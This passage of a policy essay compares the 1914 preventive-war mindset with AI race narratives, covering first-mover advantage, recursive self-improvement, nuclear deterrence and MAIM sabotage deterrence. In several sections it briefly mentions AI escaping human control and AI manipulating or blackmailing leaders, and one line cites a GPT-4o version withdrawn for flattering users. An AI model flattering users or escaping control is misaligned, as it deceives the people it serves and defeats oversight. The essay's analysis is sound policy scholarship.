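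Preventive motives are also much more common. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Taylor's claim is sweeping, but even if it holds for only half of those wars, false beliefs had many more chances to do harm through long-term fears than through fear of an imminent attack.

A race can also start because a government misjudges its rival rather than the value of being first. *Historical Trends on Preemption* describes the Manhattan Project as a preemptive race against "supposed parallel efforts in Nazi Germany". The bomb was as powerful as its builders had hoped, but Germany was nowhere near having one. In the model, this is an error in *p*, the chance that the rival will move. A government that overestimates *p* can decide to move first even if its threshold for doing so is correct.

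According to the same study, some Americans called for a preventive war when only the United States had the bomb, but they never got a serious hearing, mainly because of a strong moral aversion to starting wars. American leaders had a large lead that they could expect to lose, much as Moltke thought Germany had in 1914, but they let the Soviet Union catch up.

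## Is there a decisive first-mover advantage in advanced AI?

Some writers on AI think that the first state to build a sufficiently advanced system could keep its lead permanently, whereas the United States let its nuclear monopoly lapse in the 1940s. The comparison with 1914 depends on whether these writers are right. If they are wrong, a government that believes them may be repeating the mistake that Van Evera saw in 1914, but otherwise a government that hurries is at least right about the advantage of being first.

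### From world domination to "speed wins"

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the prize for being first a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Mateusz examined the idea in a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis and found that for years people who spoke of an AI race often meant ordinary economic competition, or left their meaning unclear.

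That changed in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to gain "robust military superiority". A US congressional commission then recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks.

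By 2025 the claim had reached official policy. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the White House's AI plan of July 2025, which describes a "race to achieve global dominance", and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, who said of military AI that "speed wins". *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes AI as a first-past-the-post contest for the United States and China, but not for other countries. A commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute makes the strongest claim, that the winner's monopoly would be "near infinite for the winner and fatal for the loser".

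Mateusz treats Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's, but military superiority is a much weaker condition than world domination. As Mateusz points out, the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Evidence that AI helps armies win battles therefore doesn't support Bostrom's claim.

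### The case for a lasting lead

The best argument for a decisive advantage starts with a company whose AI can do the work of its researchers. The company runs many copies, which work day and night and think faster than people. They build a better AI, which then finds further improvements, a process called recursive self-improvement. A rival that started a few months behind falls further back each month. Eventually the leader applies its AI to weapons, cyberattack and industry, and gains military superiority before the rival can respond.

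*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026) predicted that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI took over research and engineering, with the first large increases within a year or two.

In 1914, a two-day head start would have lost its value once both armies had finished mobilizing. The claim about AI is that the side that starts late never catches up. For that to be true, one side's lead must last until AI progress begins to compound, the compounding must be strong enough to widen the lead, and the wider lead must produce military power that even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist.

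### How long leads last

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), no later model has led for even a third as long. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

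These changes show that no company has kept a long lead, but they are weak evidence about countries, because every model that set a new high in Epoch's data between November 2025 and April 2026 came from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, all American companies. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese, so the lag between open-weight and closed models is a better guide to the gap between the United States and China. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January.

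The two figures do not fit together well. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. Other measures also suggest a lag of more than four months. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, puts the gap at roughly three to seven months since early 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The June issue of *The Epoch Brief* says the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

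Ordinary users would notice a smaller difference. Stanford HAI (2026) reports ratings from a public site with no fixed test, where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and the best model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had 1,424. The ratings work like those in chess, so a 79-point lead means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61 percent of the time.

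All these comparisons could understate the lead. Companies may have stronger unreleased models, and Interconnects notes that the tests use simple setups rather than the coding tools that models train with.

Leads in AI are short partly because knowledge spreads between companies. Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, give several examples. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies can also train a model on a rival's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16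 million exchanges with its models.

Most of these leaks require a product that outsiders can see or use. A laboratory that kept its best system for its own research would give competitors less to copy, though spies might still steal it. Arbel and Tokson also concede that some technological leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and skills that are hard to write down. If progress in AI comes to depend mainly on chips and electricity, a lead could last longer than AI leads have in the past two years.

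So far, leaders in AI models have not stayed ahead. The current leader is months ahead, and the case for a decisive advantage depends on whether a lead of that length could become enough.

### When a lead grows by itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most careful recent attempt to measure the compounding in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without more researchers or chips, and call this self-sustaining acceleration.

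Their model turns on algorithmic efficiency. If a new method gets the same performance from a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. But improvements also become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Progress accelerates by itself only if the help from AI grows faster than the difficulty. The condition is

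return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

The return to research is how fast efficiency grows compared with research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They put the effect of efficiency on capability at about 6.5, so one point on Epoch's index takes about 15 percent more efficiency. If a company adds no people or chips, each point must therefore make research at least 15 percent more productive, or the next point will come more slowly. They roughly estimate that each point has made research 9 percent more productive since coding agents appeared, and they think this gain is rising.

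The same threshold determines whether a lead widens. Suppose two laboratories have equal staff and chips, but one is four months behind and learns nothing from the other. It will stay four months behind, but the gap in capability will shrink if progress slows as research gets harder, which happens below the threshold, and grow if progress speeds up, which happens above it. The table shows the capability gap that a constant four-month lead would produce at different speeds of progress. For comparison, about 24 points separate GPT-4 from GPT-5, which OpenAI released two and a half years later.

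| Speed of progress | Points a year | Value of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Half the recent rate | 7 | 2 points |
| The recent rate | 14 | 5 points |
| Four times the recent rate | 56 | 19 points |
| Ten times the recent rate | 140 | 47 points |

This weakens one of Arbel and Tokson's objections. They argue that unless self-improvement brings exponential returns, competitors will catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves. But a competitor that starts four months late remains four months late unless it can copy the leader or grow its resources faster. If progress has sped up by then, those four months will matter more than they do now.

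AI's distance from the threshold is uncertain, because both the 15 percent and the 9 percent figures could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of annual algorithmic progress that range from 2.5-fold, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, to tenfold, for the whole process. If research effort still triples each year, these estimates give very different thresholds.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency each year | Productivity gain needed for each point |
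|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would already be enough, but this does not show that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

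The 9 percent figure relies on self-reports from AI companies and their staff. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff said about four times. Anthropic also says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Epoch's top score rose by about 16 points between early 2025 and April 2026. Compounded over those points, a twofold gain is about 4 percent a point, a fourfold gain 9 percent and an eightfold gain 14 percent. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

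Other news from the laboratories points the same way but does not settle the question. A September post by OpenAI, linked by Willison (2026), describes how coding agents have changed its researchers' daily work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar shift, from engineers writing their own code to agents writing and editing whole files. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the trend is unlikely to stall, but human review of code has already become a bottleneck at the company.

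Human review is only one possible bottleneck. An AI that writes code ten times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run its experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts" that stop by themselves. If training a model has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI can make only one of them cheaper, the total cost can fall by at most half. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as much at the broader skills that an economy or an army needs.

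Epoch's index has risen in a straight line since reasoning models like o1 began to arrive in September 2024, while companies were adding researchers and chips very quickly. But *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that improvements could begin to amplify one another before anyone sees an acceleration, and that fast progress can also occur without such amplification. The straight line is therefore weak evidence for or against amplification.

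In METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It is unclear whether AI can turn a small lead into a large one, and the answer could change within a few generations of models.

### Customers and battlefields

A lead in AI already brings in money, but it doesn't secure a company's position in the market. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI products have few network effects, unlike a telephone network, which becomes more useful to its subscribers as others join. Many customers can switch models when a cheaper or better one appears, and they care about speed and reliability as well as capability, so the most capable system doesn't win every sale. They acknowledge that lasting commercial advantages could still emerge. So far there is little sign of one that a rival could not overcome.

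The military benefits are clearer. Späth reports that AI helped the Israeli army generate about 100 targets a day in Gaza, where it had previously generated about 50 a year. In tests, an American targeting cell of 20 people using AI matched the efficiency of a cell of 2,000 in the Iraq War. The United States used the same system to help select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines.

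These examples show that AI saves time and staff, but they don't show that it wins wars. A list of targets is useful only to an army with the missiles to hit them and a plan for what to do afterward. Späth also finds that open models repeatedly catch up with the best closed ones within months, which he calls a rubber-band effect. This is hard to reconcile with his view that the contest between the United States and China is first-past-the-post, unless chips and industrial capacity, rather than models, decide it.

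AI could even make conquest harder. James Fearon, whose bargaining model showed how a first-strike advantage makes peace harder to keep, discusses AGI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He guesses that once several states have AGI, it will favor the defender in conventional war, because attackers must cross open ground and AI will make them easier to see and hit. Machine guns and magazine rifles helped defenders for the same reason.

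Before then, the first state to use AGI well might gain a temporary advantage. Fearon gives the example of China using better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also says that if one side could find every weakness in its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications, its conventional forces would become much more effective for a while. So there is a real military first-mover advantage, but it is probably limited and temporary, as it was at Liège.

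### Can AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

An AI leader would have to overcome nuclear weapons to gain a decisive advantage over China, Russia or the United States. Fearon argues that these weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon thinks that even if AGI made one country enormously rich, that country could not safely conquer a state that could still retaliate.

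He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

AGI could change this only if it allowed a state to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to block nearly all of those that survived. Fearon considers both unlikely. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. As a hypothetical example, if an enemy has 200 weapons and the attack on each has an independent 99 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying them all is only 13 percent. At 99.9 percent it is 82 percent, which leaves nearly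 a one-in-five chance of retaliation.

The enemy could also make the task harder. It could build decoys, disconnect its weapons from outside networks, or move submarines into large lakes where submarine hunters could not reach them. Against a very good missile defense, it could use missiles that change course unpredictably or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses.

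A cyberattack is the most serious difficulty for this argument. The calculation above treats each weapon as a separate problem, but weapons may depend on the same command system, so one attack could disable many at once. Fearon answers that states already keep these systems partly disconnected and could disconnect them further. Arbel and Tokson likewise say that many Chinese nuclear systems are not networked. Fearon adds that disabling communications would work only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

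Speed could also favor the attacker. Fearon's countermeasures take time to build, and he accepts that AGI could improve one side's chances in a first strike before the other side adapts. If AI progressed very rapidly, a defender might not have the years it needs. But the attacker would also need time to build sensors and missiles and to train people or machines to use them. Epoch AI reports a related criticism by two of its researchers, who say that predictions about advanced technology often assume more capable AI without asking how hard the technology would be to build. A leader could gain a decisive advantage through speed only if it could build and deploy its weapons faster than the other side could hide or protect its own.

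The Lowy Institute commentary holds that the winner's advantage would be so great that mutual deterrence would dissolve. This directly challenges Fearon's conclusion, but it assumes the point in dispute. To prove it, the commentary would need to explain how the winner could prevent retaliation.

A state might also dominate its rivals without disarming them. Bostrom's definition covers advantages of every kind, and an AI that could manipulate or blackmail a country's leaders would make its missiles irrelevant. Fearon admits he does not know what could be done against such a system. He replies that if writers may assume AGI has any power that physics allows, no policy could protect against it. On that assumption, he argues, racing to build it would also make little sense, because nobody could trust their own government with it. This is a good objection to racing, but it does not show that such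 an AI is impossible.

A leader could also gain a great deal without dominating the world. It might win disputes over places that matter less to its rival, or negotiate better terms, while the rival's homeland stayed safe. Mateusz calls this a non-decisive advantage and notes that most advocates of racing don't explain how they would use one.

Fearon makes a strong case that no state could count on escaping nuclear retaliation, at least from an enemy that protects its weapons well. His case is weaker against capabilities that nobody can yet describe, so Bostrom's claim remains undecided in principle. Little evidence supports it as a forecast about the next few years.

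### A race without a finishing line

The space race had a clear end, when Americans landed on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has none, since each side can keep improving its systems after the other has pulled ahead. They say the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the competitor, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott, a former American diplomat who later worked on AI safety at Microsoft, writes that nobody agrees on what AGI is, so its arrival may be gradual rather than a single event.

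This is a good reason to doubt that being first to AGI, however defined, would settle anything by itself. But even a contest with no finish line can reach a point after which one side cannot catch up. That could happen if one country reached self-sustaining acceleration well before the others and they could not copy its methods. Arbel and Tokson accept that the advantages of AI far beyond human ability are "potentially enormous", and their main objection to racing for it is that nobody yet knows how to control it.

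Different evidence would change the verdict on each part of the claim.

| Claim | Verdict in late 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader in AI models stays ahead | False so far | A gap that kept growing for several years |
| AI research by AI widens a lead | Undecided | Faster progress without faster growth in staff and chips |
| The leader gains lasting control of the market | Unsupported so far | Customers who cannot easily switch |
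| The leader gains a military advantage | True, but probably temporary | Rivals that adopt the same tools just as quickly |
| The leader can overcome nuclear deterrence | Undecided in principle, unlikely soon | A reliable way to track submarines or disable command systems |

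## Do AI race narratives repeat the pattern of 1914?

German leaders in 1914 acted on a forecast of what the Russian army could do by 1917, and the war began before anyone could find out whether the forecast was right. AI race narratives also rely on a forecast, that whoever gets there first will win. Governments that believe it may act on it long before anyone knows how much of an advantage a lead in AI gives.

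### Attacking to stop a rival's breakthrough

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the speed of progress toward AGI and AGI's real effects matter less for stability than what leaders believe about them. A state might attack because it expected its rival to gain an unbeatable lead, or because it had already built AGI and wanted to stop others from catching up. Either attack would be preventive, like the war Moltke wanted.

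The targets could include laboratories, chip factories, data centers, power stations and the researchers themselves. Mueller lists missile strikes, cyberattacks, assassination and sabotage so subtle that the victim might not notice it as possible methods.

He does not think such attacks are likely in every case. Belief in a decisive lead gives a motive to attack, but deterrence must also fail, and it usually works. Nobody could bomb American data centers anonymously, and the response might be nuclear. Quiet attacks are harder to deter because they take few resources and the attacker may hope to stay hidden.

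Whether an attack is worth making depends on how decisive a state believes its rival's lead would be and how much the state would lose by attacking. Suppose, as an invented example, that a state would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive lead, but only 20 if the lead were limited and temporary. An attack has an even chance of preventing the lead. It is worth making if half the loss from the rival's lead, multiplied by the chance that the rival would otherwise get ahead, is greater than the loss from attacking.

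| Type of attack | Cost to the attacker | Worth it, if the lead is decisive, when the rival's chance is above | Worth it, if the lead is limited, when the rival's chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 2 | 4% | 20% |
| Missile strike on data centers | 30 | 60% | Never |

A state that mistakes a limited lead for a decisive one might therefore consider a missile strike it would otherwise rule out, and it would have reason to try a cyberattack on very slight suspicion. The example makes attacking look too attractive, because sabotage may only delay a project, and a cyberattack that the victim traces could do the attacker far more harm than the assumed 2.

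Chinese leaders may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that they could be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A government that thought this way would not be afraid of coming second.

Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the American government has fairly little influence over this, because companies and individuals seeking investment have strong reasons to make bigger promises.

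### Haste without an attack

Belief in a decisive lead could also be harmful even if no one attacks. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that competition leads companies to cut corners on safety. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Outside testers once had months to test some new models, but by 2025 they often had days or weeks. Better testing methods could explain some of this change, but Brundage replies that companies would then have fixed more of the known problems before release. He cites a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered its users.

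These are examples of companies competing for customers, which they would do even if nobody believed in a decisive lead. They show that competition produces haste, but not how much the race narrative adds. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes an extreme case of what the narrative could add, in which a government releases a system it knows is unsafe because it is more afraid that the other side will release one first. Haste also made Russia's 1914 invasion of East Prussia more dangerous, but mostly for the Russian army, whereas an AI that escaped human control could harm many countries besides the one that built it.

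Brundage also fears what he calls preemptive war, though most of his examples are preventive in the sense used for 1914. He thinks the usual reassurances from the Cold War are weaker for AI, because the superpowers had years to work out deterrence and build habits of negotiation, whereas the balance in AI could shift within weeks or months. He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to one another faster than people can intervene. That would remove even the few hours ministers had in July 1914, but only if governments had already let machines make such decisions.

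### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, draws the opposite conclusion about speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close a rival is or what it intends. In her view, AI worsens Jervis's security dilemma because progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters, where nobody can count it like missiles. Kreps therefore wants to shorten this period, with enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress. Once AGI exists, she thinks, it could help leaders predict how a rival would respond to a blockade or a threat.

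The events of 1914 only partly support the idea that better information about rivals makes war less likely. Better information would have calmed Joffre, who thought Germany had a secret one-week head start. But German leaders were frightened by what they knew about Russia's Great Program. An accurate view of a rival's growing strength can make a preventive war more tempting.

Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as on speed, and a race encourages secrecy. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't, and that China might see an advantage in hiding its own. She also expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would mean a long period of uncertainty. Brundage, however, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain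 period will be short whether or not anyone tries to speed up development, and so will the time to prepare.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes a way to turn the fear of a rival's breakthrough into a source of stability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. As IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains, they expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival builds such a system alone, and so to stop that rival, by force if necessary. If every power knows this, none will try to build one alone. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's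 mutual assured destruction.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the threats as escalating from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centers or chip supplies. It lists precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program and Allied sabotage of the German bomb project in the Second World War. These show that states do sabotage weapons programs. But the targets could not easily do the same in return, and the Allies were already at war with Germany, so the precedents are weak evidence of whether mutual threats would keep the peace.

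Much of the criticism concerns what states can observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that a rival's progress is hard to monitor. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a related assumption, that outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of AI progress in time. A state may attack too early and start a conflict over an ordinary product, or attack too late to achieve anything.

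*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat works only if the important decision makers believe in it, and someone will always be unaware of it or unconvinced. Better chips and algorithms would also make such a regime temporary. But the paper concedes that an open race raises the risk of escalation too. Supporters of the proposal rely on this point. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that the attempt to build superintelligence would create severe tension between states with or without MAIM. If states are going to consider sabotage anyway, they would be better off knowing in advance what would provoke it.

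That is a good argument for clear warnings, but MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A state that can retaliate after a first strike has little reason to hurry. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival finishes its AI project, because afterward it may be too late. The threat therefore encourages the early action that secure nuclear forces were supposed to make unnecessary. MAIM also depends on leaders believing that a lead would be decisive. If they are wrong, they will be threatening to attack each other over something much less dangerous than they suppose.

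### The two cases side by side

The pre-1914 belief in attack and the belief in a decisive AI lead differ in several ways that affect how dangerous they are.

| Feature | Europe in 1914 | AI in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the belief | Officers in the main continental armies and many civilians | Some American officials, company leaders and analysts; Chinese leaders' views are unclear |
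| Who gains from it | Armies that want money and independence | Companies that want investment; armed services that want better technology |
| How much rivals can see | Signs of most secret measures within a day | Released models and large data centers, but little of what happens inside laboratories |
| Time to respond | Hours or days | Months so far |
| What moving first consists of | Mobilizing and, for Germany, attacking Belgium | Training and using a better system sooner |

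American officials have used race language openly. *Please don't win the AI race* quotes a speech in which Donald Trump said that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it". The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence, his preferred name for AI. He promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In the same speech, he said that AI had "some bad elements" that countries had to manage carefully.

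China's public language is more cooperative. In July Xi Jinping said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities. Chinese leaders may still want to be first. Calling for cooperation suits a country that is behind in the best models and wants others to adopt its open ones. Praising attack similarly suited generals before 1914, who needed their men to charge.

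Conduct is better evidence of belief, and American conduct has been inconsistent. Before the September summit, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that chips licensed for sale to China had still not shipped. A government convinced that the first country to AGI would rule the others would have little reason to license the chips at all. Yet days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who traces the new restrictions to divisions within the administration, so there may be no single American belief about AI.

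Governments depend on the companies that gain from the race narrative to explain what AI can do, much as ministers in 1914 depended on their general staffs. Unlike the general staffs, however, AI companies don't write war plans or command troops. The armed services have their own reasons to want a lead. Jacobsen and Liebetrau, in *Artificial intelligence military superiority*, connect the idea of an AI arms race to a belief in technological superiority that has dominated American military thinking since the 1970s. They argue that politicians and the press were not its only source. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, urges the "Free World" to win the race to AGI, though it warns that the winner would still face the risk of extinction.

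The most important difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that Germany could not mobilize without invading Belgium, so its first move was an act of war. A company that trains a better model has attacked nobody, and its rivals can respond by training their own. An AI race becomes a war only if some government separately decides to use force. This gives leaders a chance to stop that leaders in 1914 did not have once Germany had mobilized.

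The comparison is closer for the slower route to war, in which a government fights because it fears its position will worsen. A government convinced that its rival will have AGI by a certain year, and that nothing can be done afterward, would think much as Moltke did when he looked ahead to 1917. Experts currently disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, which makes it harder for leaders to settle on a date by which they must act.

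Taiwan is the closest parallel to Liège. American companies rely heavily on its factories for their most advanced chips, and those factories cannot be moved quickly. The Germans could use the railway through Liège soon after they took the city, but an invader would find it much harder to run a chip factory that depends on foreign machines and suppliers, even if the fighting left it undamaged. China might still gain by cutting off America's chip supply, so both sides have reason to worry about the island, though their quarrel over it is much older than the AI race.

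### When racing is not a mistake

Sagan argued that offensive plans before 1914 served allies, and American work on military AI could do the same. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and other allies, and better targeting, drones and cyber defenses could help it keep those promises. An American official could support all of this without believing that a lead in AI would be decisive.

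Asking whether an action suits the commitment is useful here, as it was for the offensives of August 1914. Adapting existing AI to the defense of an ally clearly passes this test. Rushing to build AGI first is harder to justify on these grounds, because the system might arrive long after the crisis it was meant for and would not protect anyone if its owners could not control it.

Lieber's explanation of 1914 suggests another possibility, that governments race because they want to dominate. Historians had to look for German ambitions in private papers, whereas the White House plan of 2025 openly names global dominance as the goal. Still, "dominance" there could mean selling more chips and software than China does. If officials seek political domination, better information about AI would change their minds only if it showed them that leading in AI could not give them what they wanted.

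Defenders of racing can also argue that it is prudent to hurry even if a decisive lead is unlikely. No country can yet be sure that a rival has stopped, so one that slows down alone may give up its lead. A country that falls behind could lose a regional war even if its nuclear weapons keep its territory safe. Wrongly holding back is also a worse mistake than racing unnecessarily, because it could leave a country at another's mercy rather than just waste money. And a country with a comfortable lead can stop to test its systems, which one level with its rival may be afraid to do.

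The first two points are strong, and they justify keeping up with a rival in military uses of AI. The comparison of errors is weaker because it leaves out accidents and the rival's response. A decisive lead would give the rival a very strong reason to sabotage the leader, while a lead that isn't decisive gives less reason to take risks to get there first. A lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to use up the extra time on safety work, and a few months would not allow much testing.

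Whether a country has to slow down alone depends partly on whether an agreement to slow down can be verified. Brundage is fairly hopeful, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centers use a lot of power, so inspectors could count both. He accepts that counting chips would not reveal how they were used. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, think broad limits on AI would require inspections so intrusive that states would refuse them. They prefer a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI.

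*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that doesn't require an agreement between rivals. It argues that an all-out race driven by hopes of a lasting first-mover advantage would be dangerous for the United States. It recommends making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defenses against whatever a rival's AI might make possible, rather than trying to win the race or slow progress. A country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to panic. European governments might have felt similarly secure in 1914 if they had been confident in their trenches, although nobody knows how to build an equally reliable defense against future AI.

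### Calls to slow down, and the replies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first. According to the news agency ANI (September 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though ETV Bharat (September 2026) reported that his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

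No chief of staff in July 1914 publicly asked both his own side and the enemy to mobilize more slowly. The essay is therefore evidence against a simple comparison in which the organizations that profit from the race always promote it. But a company gives up much less by promising to admit evaluators than by promising to stop. Leading companies could also benefit from rules that newer competitors would struggle to meet. Amodei's 2024 call for military superiority shows that a person can want both a slower pace and a lead.

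During his White House visit on 24 September, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Two days later, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

During the same visit, the two countries nevertheless agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese statements, which match closely except that Washington calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The agreement went further than the leaders' May meeting in Beijing, where they discussed safeguards but signed nothing.

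The talks had gained some substance by November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but he also said the two countries would keep competing. After the meeting he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) attributes the news to him alone. If his account is accurate, the understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the control of nuclear weapons.

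An incident channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident or a criminal's cyberattack for the start of a war. In July 1914 Grey could not even get the main rivals to a conference. Human control of weapons would also make a flash war less likely. But these measures do little about long-term fears like Germany's fear of Russia. Even with a hotline, Chinese leaders would not know where they will stand in five years if American chip restrictions continue, and Americans would still worry about what China would do with a lead.

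The American and Chinese governments were still fighting over chips when their leaders met in Shenzhen. That week, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the latest American restrictions, and Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, told reporters that the summit would not change America's basic decision to compete. Chip restrictions are far milder than a preventive war, and the United States may have good reasons for them. But they give China a reason to expect its position to worsen, as Germany expected in 1914.
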